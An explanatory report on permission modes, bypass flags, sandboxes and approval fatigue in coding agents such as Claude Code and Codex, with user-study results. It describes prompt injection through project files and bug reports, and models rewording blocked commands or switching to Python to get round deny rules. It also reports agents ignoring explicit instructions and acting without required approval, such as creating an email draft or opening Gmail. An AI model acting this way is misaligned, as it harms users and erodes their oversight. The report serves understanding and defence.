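# Permission-Bypass Flags in AI Coding Tools: What They Remove and Who Is Responsible

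## How a coding agent acts and when it asks for approval

A coding agent is a program in which a language model carries out software tasks by running commands, editing files and calling services. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Older programming assistants suggested code for a programmer to accept or ignore, whereas a coding agent acts directly on the programmer's machine and can install packages, delete directories or upload a changed program to a shared repository. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so most coding agents can ask a person for approval before they act, through what is called a permission prompt. Most also have a bypass flag, a start-up option or setting that turns off all or nearly all of these prompts.

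Three parties have a stake in what the agent then does. The user, usually a programmer, starts and directs the agent. The vendor is the company that makes and supplies it. The organisation is the employer or client the user works for, whose systems the agent can reach. Sometimes only two parties are involved. A hobbyist has no organisation, and an Anthropic engineer who uses Claude Code at work has an employer that is also the vendor.

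### The agent's cycle

A language model produces only text, so it needs a program, called a harness, to carry out actions. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model can answer with a tool call, which is a structured request for one action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or a file edit. The harness performs the action, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model answers with text alone. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), Codex runs on the same loop.

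Anthropic's documentation illustrates the cycle with a small task. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". In the first turn, the model requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests, and the program returns output showing three failures. In the second turn, the model requests the contents of `auth.ts` and the matching test file. In the third, it requests an edit to `auth.ts` and then another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth turn is a sentence telling the user that the bug is fixed.

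The program's permission mode determines which tool calls run without a permission prompt, and therefore how often the program interrupts such a task. In Manual mode, Claude Code can read files inside the project without approval but needs approval for most edits and shell commands. The task above would therefore trigger three prompts, for the first test run, the edit and the second test run. According to Anthropic, current versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in a different mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place, so users who want to approve actions themselves have to switch to Manual.

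When Claude Code asks for approval to run a shell command in Manual mode, it shows a short description (such as "Run the test suite"), the command and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command once, approve it and turn off further prompts for commands of that kind, or refuse. If the user refuses with a comment, Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason and the work continues. If there is no comment, Claude Code stops the turn. When a stored rule blocks the call, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

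A user can easily answer three approval prompts with care. But larger jobs require dozens of tool calls, and some sessions require hundreds. Approval fatigue then becomes a concern, meaning that the user's attention declines after many similar prompts.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Between the model's request and the action, the program runs a series of checks. Users and organisations can store rules for it in settings files. An allow rule lets a matching tool call run unasked, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a deny rule refuses the call. Anthropic documents the order in which Claude Code applies them:

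1. Hooks, which are scripts that the user or organisation has written to inspect calls, run first and can refuse a call outright.
2. Deny rules come next, and a match ends the matter.
3. A matching ask rule sends the call to the user.
4. The permission mode may approve the call.
5. An allow rule may approve it, and so may the program's own list of harmless actions, such as listing a directory.
6. Whatever is still undecided goes to the user as a permission prompt.

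In Claude Code, a more specific rule does not override a broader one that comes earlier in the order. A deny rule covering every command of Amazon's cloud tool (`aws *`) therefore blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if an allow rule names that exact command. The order also varies between products. Docker's *Permissions* gives it as deny, then allow, then ask, so a call that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule prompts the user in Claude Code but runs without a prompt under Docker's order.

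A user could also write "never delete anything" in the request, or in a file of standing instructions that the program shows the model. This is much weaker than a limit the program enforces, because the instruction is one more piece of text for the model to act on. Anthropic says that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the program allows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares relying on such instruction files to asking the agent to promise to behave.

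Coding agents sometimes fail to follow explicit instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 56 of them, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. The model ignored the instruction in 38 reports, and in 28 the program had dropped it when summarising a long conversation to save space (a report can count under both). A model that followed instructions more reliably would not fix the second problem. Because the study collected reports of things that went wrong, its counts show that the failure happens, but not how often it happens across ordinary sessions.

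A refused call does not run, regardless of what the model has forgotten or misread, but the model may achieve the same result with a different call. For example, if a user blocks `rm`, the usual delete command, the model can still delete a file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which a shell command bypassed the limits on the program's built-in file tools, and 52 in which a filter on command text missed what the command would do. University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code warns that the built-in tools and the shell can both reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic has narrowed this gap by applying file rules to common shell commands such as `cat`, which prints a file. The rules still do not cover a script that opens files itself, and the documentation says that a rule about a shell command "isn't a security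 boundary around the program".

### Forms of approval

A user can give approval for one action, for a session or for a whole plan, or through a stored rule. These forms of approval differ in how much the user has seen when giving it.

Approval for one action is the narrowest form and covers only the command the user sees. Session approval covers a kind of action until the session ends. For example, a Claude Code user can choose to stop approval prompts for file edits, but the prompts resume in the next session.

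When a user makes the same choice for a shell command, Claude Code writes an allow rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to every later session in that repository. In the test-fixing task, a user who picked this option at the first prompt would not see the third prompt, or a prompt for `npm test` a month later. What a rule permits depends on its wording. `git log *` covers only commands that display a project's history, while `git *` covers every command of the version-control program git, including those that discard work. `devbox run *` permits more than it appears to, because it matches any command run through the development environment, including `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current directory. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises storing precise rules such as `cargo test` and avoiding broad ones such as `python`, because broad rules often remove the boundary they are meant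 to preserve.

A coding agent can offer to save a rule when the user is poorly placed to judge it. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt that followed a simple request to replace one word in a file outside the project directory. The prompt showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched the file for both words. It also included an option not to ask again for `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place. As worded, that option covers later rewrites of other files, which the user had no reason to consider when making the request.

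Some stored rules come from other people. A project's settings file can contain allow rules, which Claude Code applies once the user confirms in a dialog that the folder is trustworthy. The dialog lists the rules, but a user who clicks through it approves in advance whatever the project's author chose to permit.

When a user approves a plan, they approve what the agent intends to do. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model explores the code and writes a proposal, and edits normally stay blocked until the user accepts it. The option the user chooses when accepting also sets the permission mode for the work that follows. They can keep reviewing each edit or hand the review to the automated reviewer. In both cases, the model generates its tool calls one by one after the approval, based on results that weren't available when the user accepted the plan.

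### What a prompt leaves out

Even the narrowest approval can authorise more than the prompt shows. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine because many Python projects have an installation file of that name. The command runs whatever the file contains. If the file includes lines that copy the user's passwords to a server, the user has authorised those lines too, without seeing them in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues, who give this example, classed 31 of their 290 reports as cases of uninformative approval. They also describe a harder case involving `cargo build`, the standard command for compiling a Rust program. It also runs build scripts from the packages the project depends on, so one malicious package can read the user's login key while the build appears to go normally.

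A careful user can read `setup.py` before answering the permission prompt. That is reasonable for one short file, but hardly anyone will do it for every package a build depends on. If the permission mode allows edits without asking, the model can also write a new script in one turn and ask to run it in the next, and the prompt will show only the script's name.

The model can also be steered by prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool result that tries to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because the program feeds every tool result back to the model as text, alongside the user's request, and the model cannot reliably tell material it should only read from instructions it should follow. An attacker who can comment on a public bug report can therefore give instructions to any agent whose user asks it to fix that bug. Of the reports that Zhong and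 colleagues gathered, 21 involved injected instructions, in places including project files, bug reports and web pages. The results included leaked secrets and lasting access to the machine for the attacker. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives prompt injection as a reason for caution in turning on network access or web search. The program checks an injected tool call like any other, but if the call reaches the user, the prompt presents it as an ordinary request from the user's own agent.

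### Asking and reach

Lecture slides from UT Austin pose two questions for any permission system: "When must it ask?" and "What can it touch?" A permission prompt addresses only the first and does not limit what an action can reach once it runs. Once the user approves `python3 setup.py`, the script runs with the user's own access to files and the network unless something else limits it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that, by default, the agent can do anything the user could do from the command line. That includes using credentials stored on the machine, such as login keys and access tokens for cloud services.

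A sandbox uses the operating system or a container (a closed-off environment for running programs) to limit what a command can read, write or reach over the network. By default, Codex confines writing to the project directory and temporary directories and keeps the network off. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Under those defaults, if a malicious `setup.py` tries to alter a settings file in the user's home directory or send a key to an outside server, the operating system blocks it regardless of what the prompt displayed or which rule matched.

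Approval prompts and limits on an agent's reach can vary independently. A user can approve every command by hand on an unprotected machine, where one mistaken approval can expose everything on it, or let an agent run without prompts in a container that holds only a copy of the project. In practice, vendors require fewer approvals when a sandbox limits the agent's reach. Codex works without asking inside its sandbox and asks when a command needs to go beyond it, so many of its prompts are requests for more reach. With its sandbox on, Claude Code runs most sandboxed shell commands without a prompt by default. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval during the work and 16 let the user limit the agent's reach.

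A sandbox does not protect anything inside its boundary, so an agent that can write to the project can also delete it. A sandbox can also be too strict for legitimate work. The 41 reports that Zhong and colleagues classify as poorly fitting sandboxes include blocked test suites and builds, and the repeated offers to rerun a failed command without the sandbox lead some users to disable it altogether.

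Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not tool calls to connected services such as a database or an issue tracker, which go through the agent program itself. What those calls can do depends on the rights of the account whose credentials the agent holds. An agent with an access token that can delete a company's production database can delete it, whether or not it has to ask for approval first. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before its own tools edit it, so the user can undo those edits, but it has no equivalent for databases or live deployments.

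## What the bypass flags switch off and what they leave on

The bypass flags in Claude Code and Codex both end the prompts, but they leave different protections in place. A bypass flag acts on one step in the series of checks between the model's request and the action. In Claude Code that step is the permission mode, which comes after hooks, deny rules and ask rules, so those earlier checks still apply. Codex has two settings, one for when the program asks and one for what a command can reach, and its `--yolo` flag turns off both.

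### The permission modes of Claude Code

Claude Code has six permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what each one lets Claude run without asking, and the table adds what happens to the remaining tool calls.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other calls |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Manual (`default` in settings files) | Reading | Claude Code asks the user |
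| `acceptEdits` | Reading, file edits and common file commands inside the project | Claude Code asks the user |
| `plan` | Reading, plus exploratory commands that the automated reviewer approves | Edits wait until the user accepts a plan |
| `auto` | Reading, most edits inside the project, and whatever the automated reviewer approves | The reviewer blocks the call and the model receives the reason |
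| `dontAsk` | Reading, plus calls that an allow rule or a hook approves | Claude Code refuses without asking |
| `bypassPermissions` | Everything except a short list of calls | Claude Code asks the user or refuses |

Some mode names can mislead. `acceptEdits`, for example, also approves file commands inside the project directory, including `rm`, which deletes files. A user who chooses it to avoid confirming every changed line also allows Claude Code to delete files there without asking. Since the first week of June 2026, Claude Code has prompted even in this mode before writing files that can run code, such as shell startup scripts (Anthropic, 2026).

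`dontAsk` ends permission prompts by refusing any call that would have prompted the user, although its name makes it sound like a bypass flag. `bypassPermissions` also ends the prompts, but it lets nearly all of those calls run. Anthropic recommends `dontAsk` for automated jobs in which someone has defined in advance what the agent can do.

Starting Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or `--permission-mode bypassPermissions` puts the session in `bypassPermissions` mode. Adding `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` instead starts the session in another mode but lets the user switch to `bypassPermissions` later. A session started without a setting like these cannot enter the mode. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*, a rule that security teams can use to detect risky program starts, matches all three options, including the one that only makes the mode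 available.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode. That figure comes from the company's own usage data and does not separate sessions inside a container, where Anthropic considers the mode appropriate, from sessions on an ordinary laptop.

### What `bypassPermissions` removes

In `bypassPermissions` mode, any tool call that the remaining checks don't catch runs immediately, with no approval prompt for the user and no automated review in its place. Anthropic says the mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions".

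The missing prompt also weakens the deny rules that remain, because a model can often reword a command to avoid them. In Manual mode, the reworded command usually still prompts the user, but in `bypassPermissions` it runs. For example, if a user blocks `git push --force` and then turns on the bypass flag, the same command written another way can run without a prompt. Allow rules have no effect in this mode, since the calls they would approve run anyway.

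The flag also lifts the protection on Claude Code's protected paths, which are files and directories that hold a repository's state or configure the agent and other tools. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before writing to one of them, even if a stored allow rule matches, and in auto mode it sends the write to the reviewer. The protected paths include `.git`, where git keeps a project's history, `.bashrc`, whose commands run when the user opens a new shell, and most of `.claude`, the directory for Claude Code's settings.

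These files matter because changes to them can have effects after the session ends. A harmful line in `.bashrc` can run days later, in a terminal where no agent is active. A new allow rule in `.claude` can reduce prompts in later sessions, including those the user starts in Manual mode.

Until late April 2026, Claude Code still prompted for writes to `.claude` and other protected paths under `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic then extended the flag to cover those writes, so existing scripts that used it began to permit more than they had when users wrote them.

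In a terminal session that can switch to `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code stops enforcing plan mode's block on edits, even if the user never switches. It still instructs the model to plan without editing, but if the model attempts an edit anyway, the edit runs, and the status bar still shows plan mode. Claude Code still enforces plan mode's blocks in non-interactive runs and in the Visual Studio Code chat panel.

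`bypassPermissions` leaves Claude Code's own sandbox on, but it can let commands run outside it. By default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox. That retry normally needs approval, but with `bypassPermissions` it can run without a prompt. A strict sandbox setting prevents these retries. If the whole program runs inside a container or virtual machine, a retry outside Claude Code's sandbox still stays inside that container or machine, whatever the setting. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments like these, without internet access.

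### What still applies

In `bypassPermissions` mode, deny rules still block matching calls, and ask rules still prompt the user. A user can therefore let the agent run almost everything without asking but still require approval for `git push`.

Claude Code supports mods, add-ons that run their own code and that Claude can write for the user. According to Anthropic, since the release of 9 November 2026 a mod's tool calls no longer raise a permission prompt, even when they match the user's own ask rule, though deny rules and organisation policy still apply. The same release lets mods that Claude writes turn on without asking in auto mode and in `bypassPermissions`. A deny rule is therefore safer than an ask rule for an action that must never happen.

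A few other calls also prompt the user in `bypassPermissions`, including questions from the model, actions in connected services that the organisation has set to ask, and messages to the user's sessions on other machines. Shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files outside the project also prompt if the user has blocked such reading. In a non-interactive run, where nobody can answer, Claude Code refuses the calls that would have prompted. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that a release of 16 November 2026 added a few more calls that ask even in this mode.

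### The check on deleting critical directories

Claude Code checks `rm` and `rmdir` commands for targets it treats as critical, including the root of the file system, the directories directly beneath it, the user's home directory, the project directory and the directories above the project. Even in `bypassPermissions` mode, it still prompts the user before running `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the home directory, and no allow rule can approve the command in advance.

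The check also flags some commands whose target is uncertain. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` empties whichever directory `DIR` names. If `DIR` is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and starts deleting from the root of the file system. Claude Code stops at such a command and explains how to rewrite it so that the shell reports an error when the variable has no value.

In a terminal, the prompt times out after two minutes in `bypassPermissions` and auto mode, unless the user presses a key to stop the countdown. If it times out, Claude Code blocks the command, gives the model alternative instructions and continues with the task. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. In the desktop app and Visual Studio Code, Anthropic removed the prompt for this mode on 22 October 2026, and Claude Code now blocks such commands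 immediately.

Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss commands, and any it misses run without a prompt in `bypassPermissions` mode. The check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so a Python script that deletes the home directory does not trigger it. Claude Code has separate checks for PowerShell on Windows, where it refuses to delete system directories in every mode. The `rm` and `rmdir` check also does not depend on what a directory contains. A folder inside the home directory that holds the only copy of someone's research data is normally not a critical path, so the agent can delete it without asking.

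Version 2.1.311, which Anthropic released between mid-October and mid-November 2026, lets users remove even this prompt. They do this by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, an environment variable (a value that a program reads when it starts). The command `rm -rf ~` can then run without confirmation.

Claude Code ignores the variable in settings files, in the desktop app, in the Visual Studio Code chat panel and in plan mode. It also has no effect if a deny or ask rule covers shell commands, file edits or reading. In its documentation, Anthropic advises using the variable only in an isolated environment whose contents the user can do without.

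### Limits on starting the mode

On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in `bypassPermissions` mode under the root account. Root is the administrator account and is exempt from most file restrictions, so a mistaken command could damage the whole machine. Claude Code skips this check when it detects that it is running inside a sandbox.

A project's own settings cannot start the mode either. If a settings file in a repository sets `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code ignores the setting and starts in Manual mode. Otherwise, the author of a malicious repository could turn off prompts for anyone who downloads it and starts Claude Code there. A project's settings can still start a terminal session in `acceptEdits`, which permits deletions within the project.

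Users can turn on `bypassPermissions` in their personal settings, and organisations can turn it on in the settings they manage. The first interactive session with the mode enabled shows a dialog for the user to accept responsibility. Administrators can block the mode altogether.

### The two controls in Codex

As OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described in May 2026, Codex has an approval policy that controls when it asks for permission and a separate sandbox mode that controls what it can access.

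OpenAI lists three common approval policies for Codex. Under `untrusted`, Codex prompts for approval before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it prompts only to go beyond the sandbox. Under `never`, it does not prompt.

Codex also has three sandbox modes. In `read-only`, it can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, it can edit files and run routine commands within the project. The `danger-full-access` mode removes the limits on files and the network.

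The `never` policy works with every sandbox mode, and its effect depends on the mode. Suppose the model tries to download a software package while Codex is in `workspace-write` with the network off. Under `on-request`, Codex asks the user whether the command can use the network. Under `never`, the command fails without a prompt, and the model receives the error and has to continue without the package. Here, `never` removes the user's chance to grant exceptions without giving the agent any additional access.

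`--yolo` is short for `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`. OpenAI's *Command line options* defines it as running every command "without approvals or sandboxing". With this flag, the package from the example would download and install without an approval prompt. A malicious `setup.py` could also send out a login key, which the default sandbox would prevent.

The flag also removes a protection similar to Claude Code's protected paths. In `workspace-write` mode, Codex makes `.git` and its own `.codex` directory read-only, and the operating system enforces this. Without the sandbox, the agent can write to both.

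`--yolo` also changes Codex's web search. By default, Codex searches an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, which reduces the agent's exposure to injected instructions on live pages. Under `--yolo`, it searches live pages unless the user has chosen otherwise. This makes the agent more likely to encounter an injected instruction in a session where nothing limits what that instruction can make it do.

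Codex's flag names, like Claude Code's mode names, are a poor guide to what they switch off. The `--full-auto` option sounds like a full bypass, but OpenAI has deprecated it in favor of `--sandbox workspace-write`, which keeps the limits on files and the network. The `--dangerously-bypass-hook-trust` option affects only whether Codex runs hooks that the user has not yet marked as trusted.

Claude Code's sandbox is optional, so `--dangerously-skip-permissions` often removes the prompts on a machine that had no other barrier. Without the sandbox, the flag gives commands roughly the same reach as `--yolo` does in Codex. Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, and users can turn off the prompts while keeping it.

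### Three actions under each setting

Three ordinary actions show the difference. An agent might delete the project's `build` folder, which holds compiled files the user can usually regenerate. It might force-push, which replaces the history in a shared repository with the local version and can erase colleagues' work. Or it might upload a private source file to an outside server.

The table covers the case where a user is at a terminal, there are no stored rules, Claude Code runs without a sandbox, and network access is off in the Codex sandbox. The entries follow from the vendors' documentation and describe intended behaviour.

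| Setting | Delete the `build` folder | Force-push | Upload a source file |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code, Manual | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Claude Code, `acceptEdits` | Runs | Prompt | Prompt |
| Claude Code, `auto` | Reviewer decides | Reviewer blocks by default | Reviewer blocks |
| Claude Code, `dontAsk` | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
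| Codex, `read-only` with `on-request` | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Codex, `workspace-write` with `on-request` | Runs | Prompt | Prompt |
| Codex, `workspace-write` with Auto-review | Runs without review | Reviewer decides | Reviewer decides |
| Codex, `workspace-write` with `never` | Runs | Fails | Fails |
| Codex, `--yolo` | Runs | Runs | Runs |

The deletion runs in every Codex setting except `read-only`, because the folder is inside the area where the agent can write. Codex's automated reviewer, Auto-review, does not check the deletion. OpenAI says Auto-review handles requests that would otherwise need approval and ignores routine actions that the sandbox already permits.

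Claude Code's reviewer does check the deletion, but the result is hard to predict. By default, it allows file operations in the project directory and blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. A `build` folder from the previous day is in the project directory and existed before the session, so the result depends on whether the reviewer treats losing files that the user can regenerate as irreversible.

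The user can clear the block on the force-push only with a specific instruction. Anthropic says "you can force-push" would not clear it, for example, because it does not name the branch. Anthropic also says the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so for the upload, the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

In the row for `never`, the force-push and the upload fail because the network is off. If the user had given that sandbox unrestricted network access, both actions would be within its limits and could run without a prompt. The same approval policy can therefore be cautious or permissive, depending on a separate network setting. Many shared repositories also have branch protection on the server, which can reject a force-push whatever mode the agent is in.

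The two bypass flags handle a more destructive command, such as `rm -rf ~`, differently. `bypassPermissions` brings up the two-minute prompt, while `--yolo`, which OpenAI defines as running every command, lets the deletion go ahead. In `workspace-write` with `never`, the sandbox protects files outside the writable area, but the project itself may be deleted if it is in the home directory.

### Five commercial agents compared

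Other agents also tend to offer either frequent prompts or little control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial products in late May and early June 2026 by setting permissions in each, giving it tasks and observing whether it kept to the settings. Codex was the only dedicated coding agent. The others were the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, and ChatGPT in its chat mode and its agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

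ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest. It required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser. ChatGPT used the browser to open Gmail without asking, although chat mode required permission for the same access.

The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting did not always make it ask before acting. In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the program had marked the call as not requiring approval. The researchers concluded that an automated reviewer sometimes acted without notice, and that a user could prevent this only by withdrawing access to the tool. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. This answer is weak evidence because a model's account of its own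 behaviour can be wrong, but the log entry supports the main finding.

In Claude Cowork, users could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions still had it when users returned to them. Codex's automated reviewer was more clearly disclosed, with a visible setting that was off by default. Users could turn it on only for a whole session, not for selected tools.

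Michael and Roesner tested the five products from the outside and treated them all as closed source, so their account of how each one reached a decision is partly inference. For Codex, they could also have read the reviewer's default policy, which OpenAI publishes in an open-source repository.

The researchers also surveyed 21 permission systems, most from academic research, for three properties: little work for the user, precisely defined policies, and enforcement that gives the same result each time. No system fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, though most of the commercial products did. They mention Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` in passing and consider it riskier than auto mode because it lacks even an automated reviewer.

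### How the defaults changed in 2026

At the start of 2026, new Claude Code sessions began in Manual mode. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in the last full week of March, describing it as a middle ground between approving every edit and using the bypass flag. According to Anthropic, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Enterprise customers kept Manual mode at first so their administrators had time to review the change. By mid-October, a further release had made auto mode the default for terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan.

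There are exceptions. Users who had already chosen another default keep it, although Claude Code may prompt them once to switch. Sessions still start in Manual mode on older versions of the program and in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the United States law on health data. Since 16 October, non-interactive runs without a chosen mode also start in Manual, including some that previously started in auto. Because nobody is present in these runs, Claude Code blocks any call that needs approval unless a stored rule or another program approves it.

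The new default changes what a user gives up with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. In January, the flag removed prompts that the user would otherwise have answered. Under the standard settings, auto mode has since ended most of those prompts, so the flag mainly removes the automated reviewer. A user who still adds it out of habit gains little convenience and loses the check that would have blocked the force-push and the upload in the table.

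According to its documentation from May and June 2026, Codex left approval to the user. It recommended `workspace-write` with `on-request` for folders under version control and `read-only` for other folders. Auto-review was available but off by default.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend its new default, auto mode, beyond coding to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Auto mode uses automated review, which Michael and Roesner had found operating unannounced in the Claude chatbot in the spring.

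## How well people judge permission prompts

A user who turns on a bypass flag loses whatever protection the permission prompts were providing. How much protection that is depends on whether users read the prompts and refuse dangerous actions. On the available evidence, most users come much closer to approving everything unread than to checking each prompt, although they look harder at some kinds of action than at others.

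### How often users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to usage data Anthropic published in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic put the figure at 93% and attributed approval fatigue to constant clicking.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands themselves. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as broad because an interpreter can run any code. These could be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or shares of only those with a rule, in which case about half did.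 62% of users have either used `bypassPermissions`, the mode in which a quarter of interactive sessions start, or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.

A high approval rate does not by itself show poor judgement, because careful users would also approve most prompts if few needed refusing. If one prompt in 200 were for a command the user ought to refuse, someone who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99.5% of them, more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. Anthropic argues that the 97% rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

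Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely, and the rejections do show that users object when they have a reason to. But part of the gap must come from the plans themselves, since a plan describes an approach in ordinary language and users can have many reasons to want a different one.

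In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65% chose, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. A plan lets the user spot a misunderstanding early, but most permission prompts show a raw command on a single line. According to Wang and colleagues, that is where the user has the least information to go on.

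### An experiment with planted commands

Usage data cannot show how often users miss dangerous commands, because nobody has checked which approved commands were dangerous. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it catches them. Anthropic's August announcement describes such an experiment on permission prompts.

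Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm. Anthropic also tested Claude Code's automated reviewer on the same commands.

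The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
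| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these figures, if a command could run only when both the reviewer and a person allowed it, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been blocked, barely more than with the reviewer alone. This is partly because people and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it let through. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116.

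The table also gives a rough idea of what a bypass flag removes. Switching to `bypassPermissions` from Manual mode removes a check that stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while switching from auto mode removes one that stopped about nine in ten. Both figures cover only dangerous commands that reached the check. The researchers planted those commands, so the experiment does not measure how often an agent would propose one.

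Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say how the researchers chose when to insert it. If they did not choose at random, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have included more people who had clicked quickly from the start, and fatigue would then explain only part of the drop. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands near the start of a session.

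Anthropic paid for the study and published it to support a change to its own product. The announcement does not list the planted commands or identify who chose them. If they were mostly of the kinds that the reviewer is instructed to block, its score would overstate its ability. The announcement also omits how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands in the same setting, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of its own employees' tool calls, so indiscriminate blocking probably does not explain the 89%.

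The testers also differed from ordinary users in that they weren't working on their own projects. A bad command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have assumed that a study environment was safe. A programmer on a work laptop would probably refuse more commands. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. Still, users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the reviewer's score.

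These are averages, and a careful individual may do far better. Anthropic's engineering post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August announcement still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Why attention fades

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them, and that repeated exposure to security warnings reduced attention. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues studied habituation using brain scans and reported that warnings that change their appearance reduce it. This research would predict habituation to a coding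 agent's prompts, because they look alike, arrive often, and approving them is nearly always the right answer.

Some programmers also say they pay less attention to permission requests than they once did. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

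A laboratory study at the National University of Singapore and MIT suggests that alertness can fade soon after a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied checks fail in two others, and had a hidden error, which the checks did not catch, in the remaining two. Participants missed 43 of 71 hidden errors. They caught 12 of the 24 that came straight after a task with a visible failure, and 1 of the 11 that came after one trouble-free task in between.

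The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Participants also judged finished code, which they could read and run, whereas people answering a permission prompt can do neither. Still, if one uneventful task can undo the effect of a failure, people are unlikely to stay alert through a long run of harmless prompts.

The participants caught 10 of 36 hidden errors in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing the results for their solutions. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Permission prompts offer no comparable feedback, because a user who approves a bad command usually finds out only if something visibly breaks.

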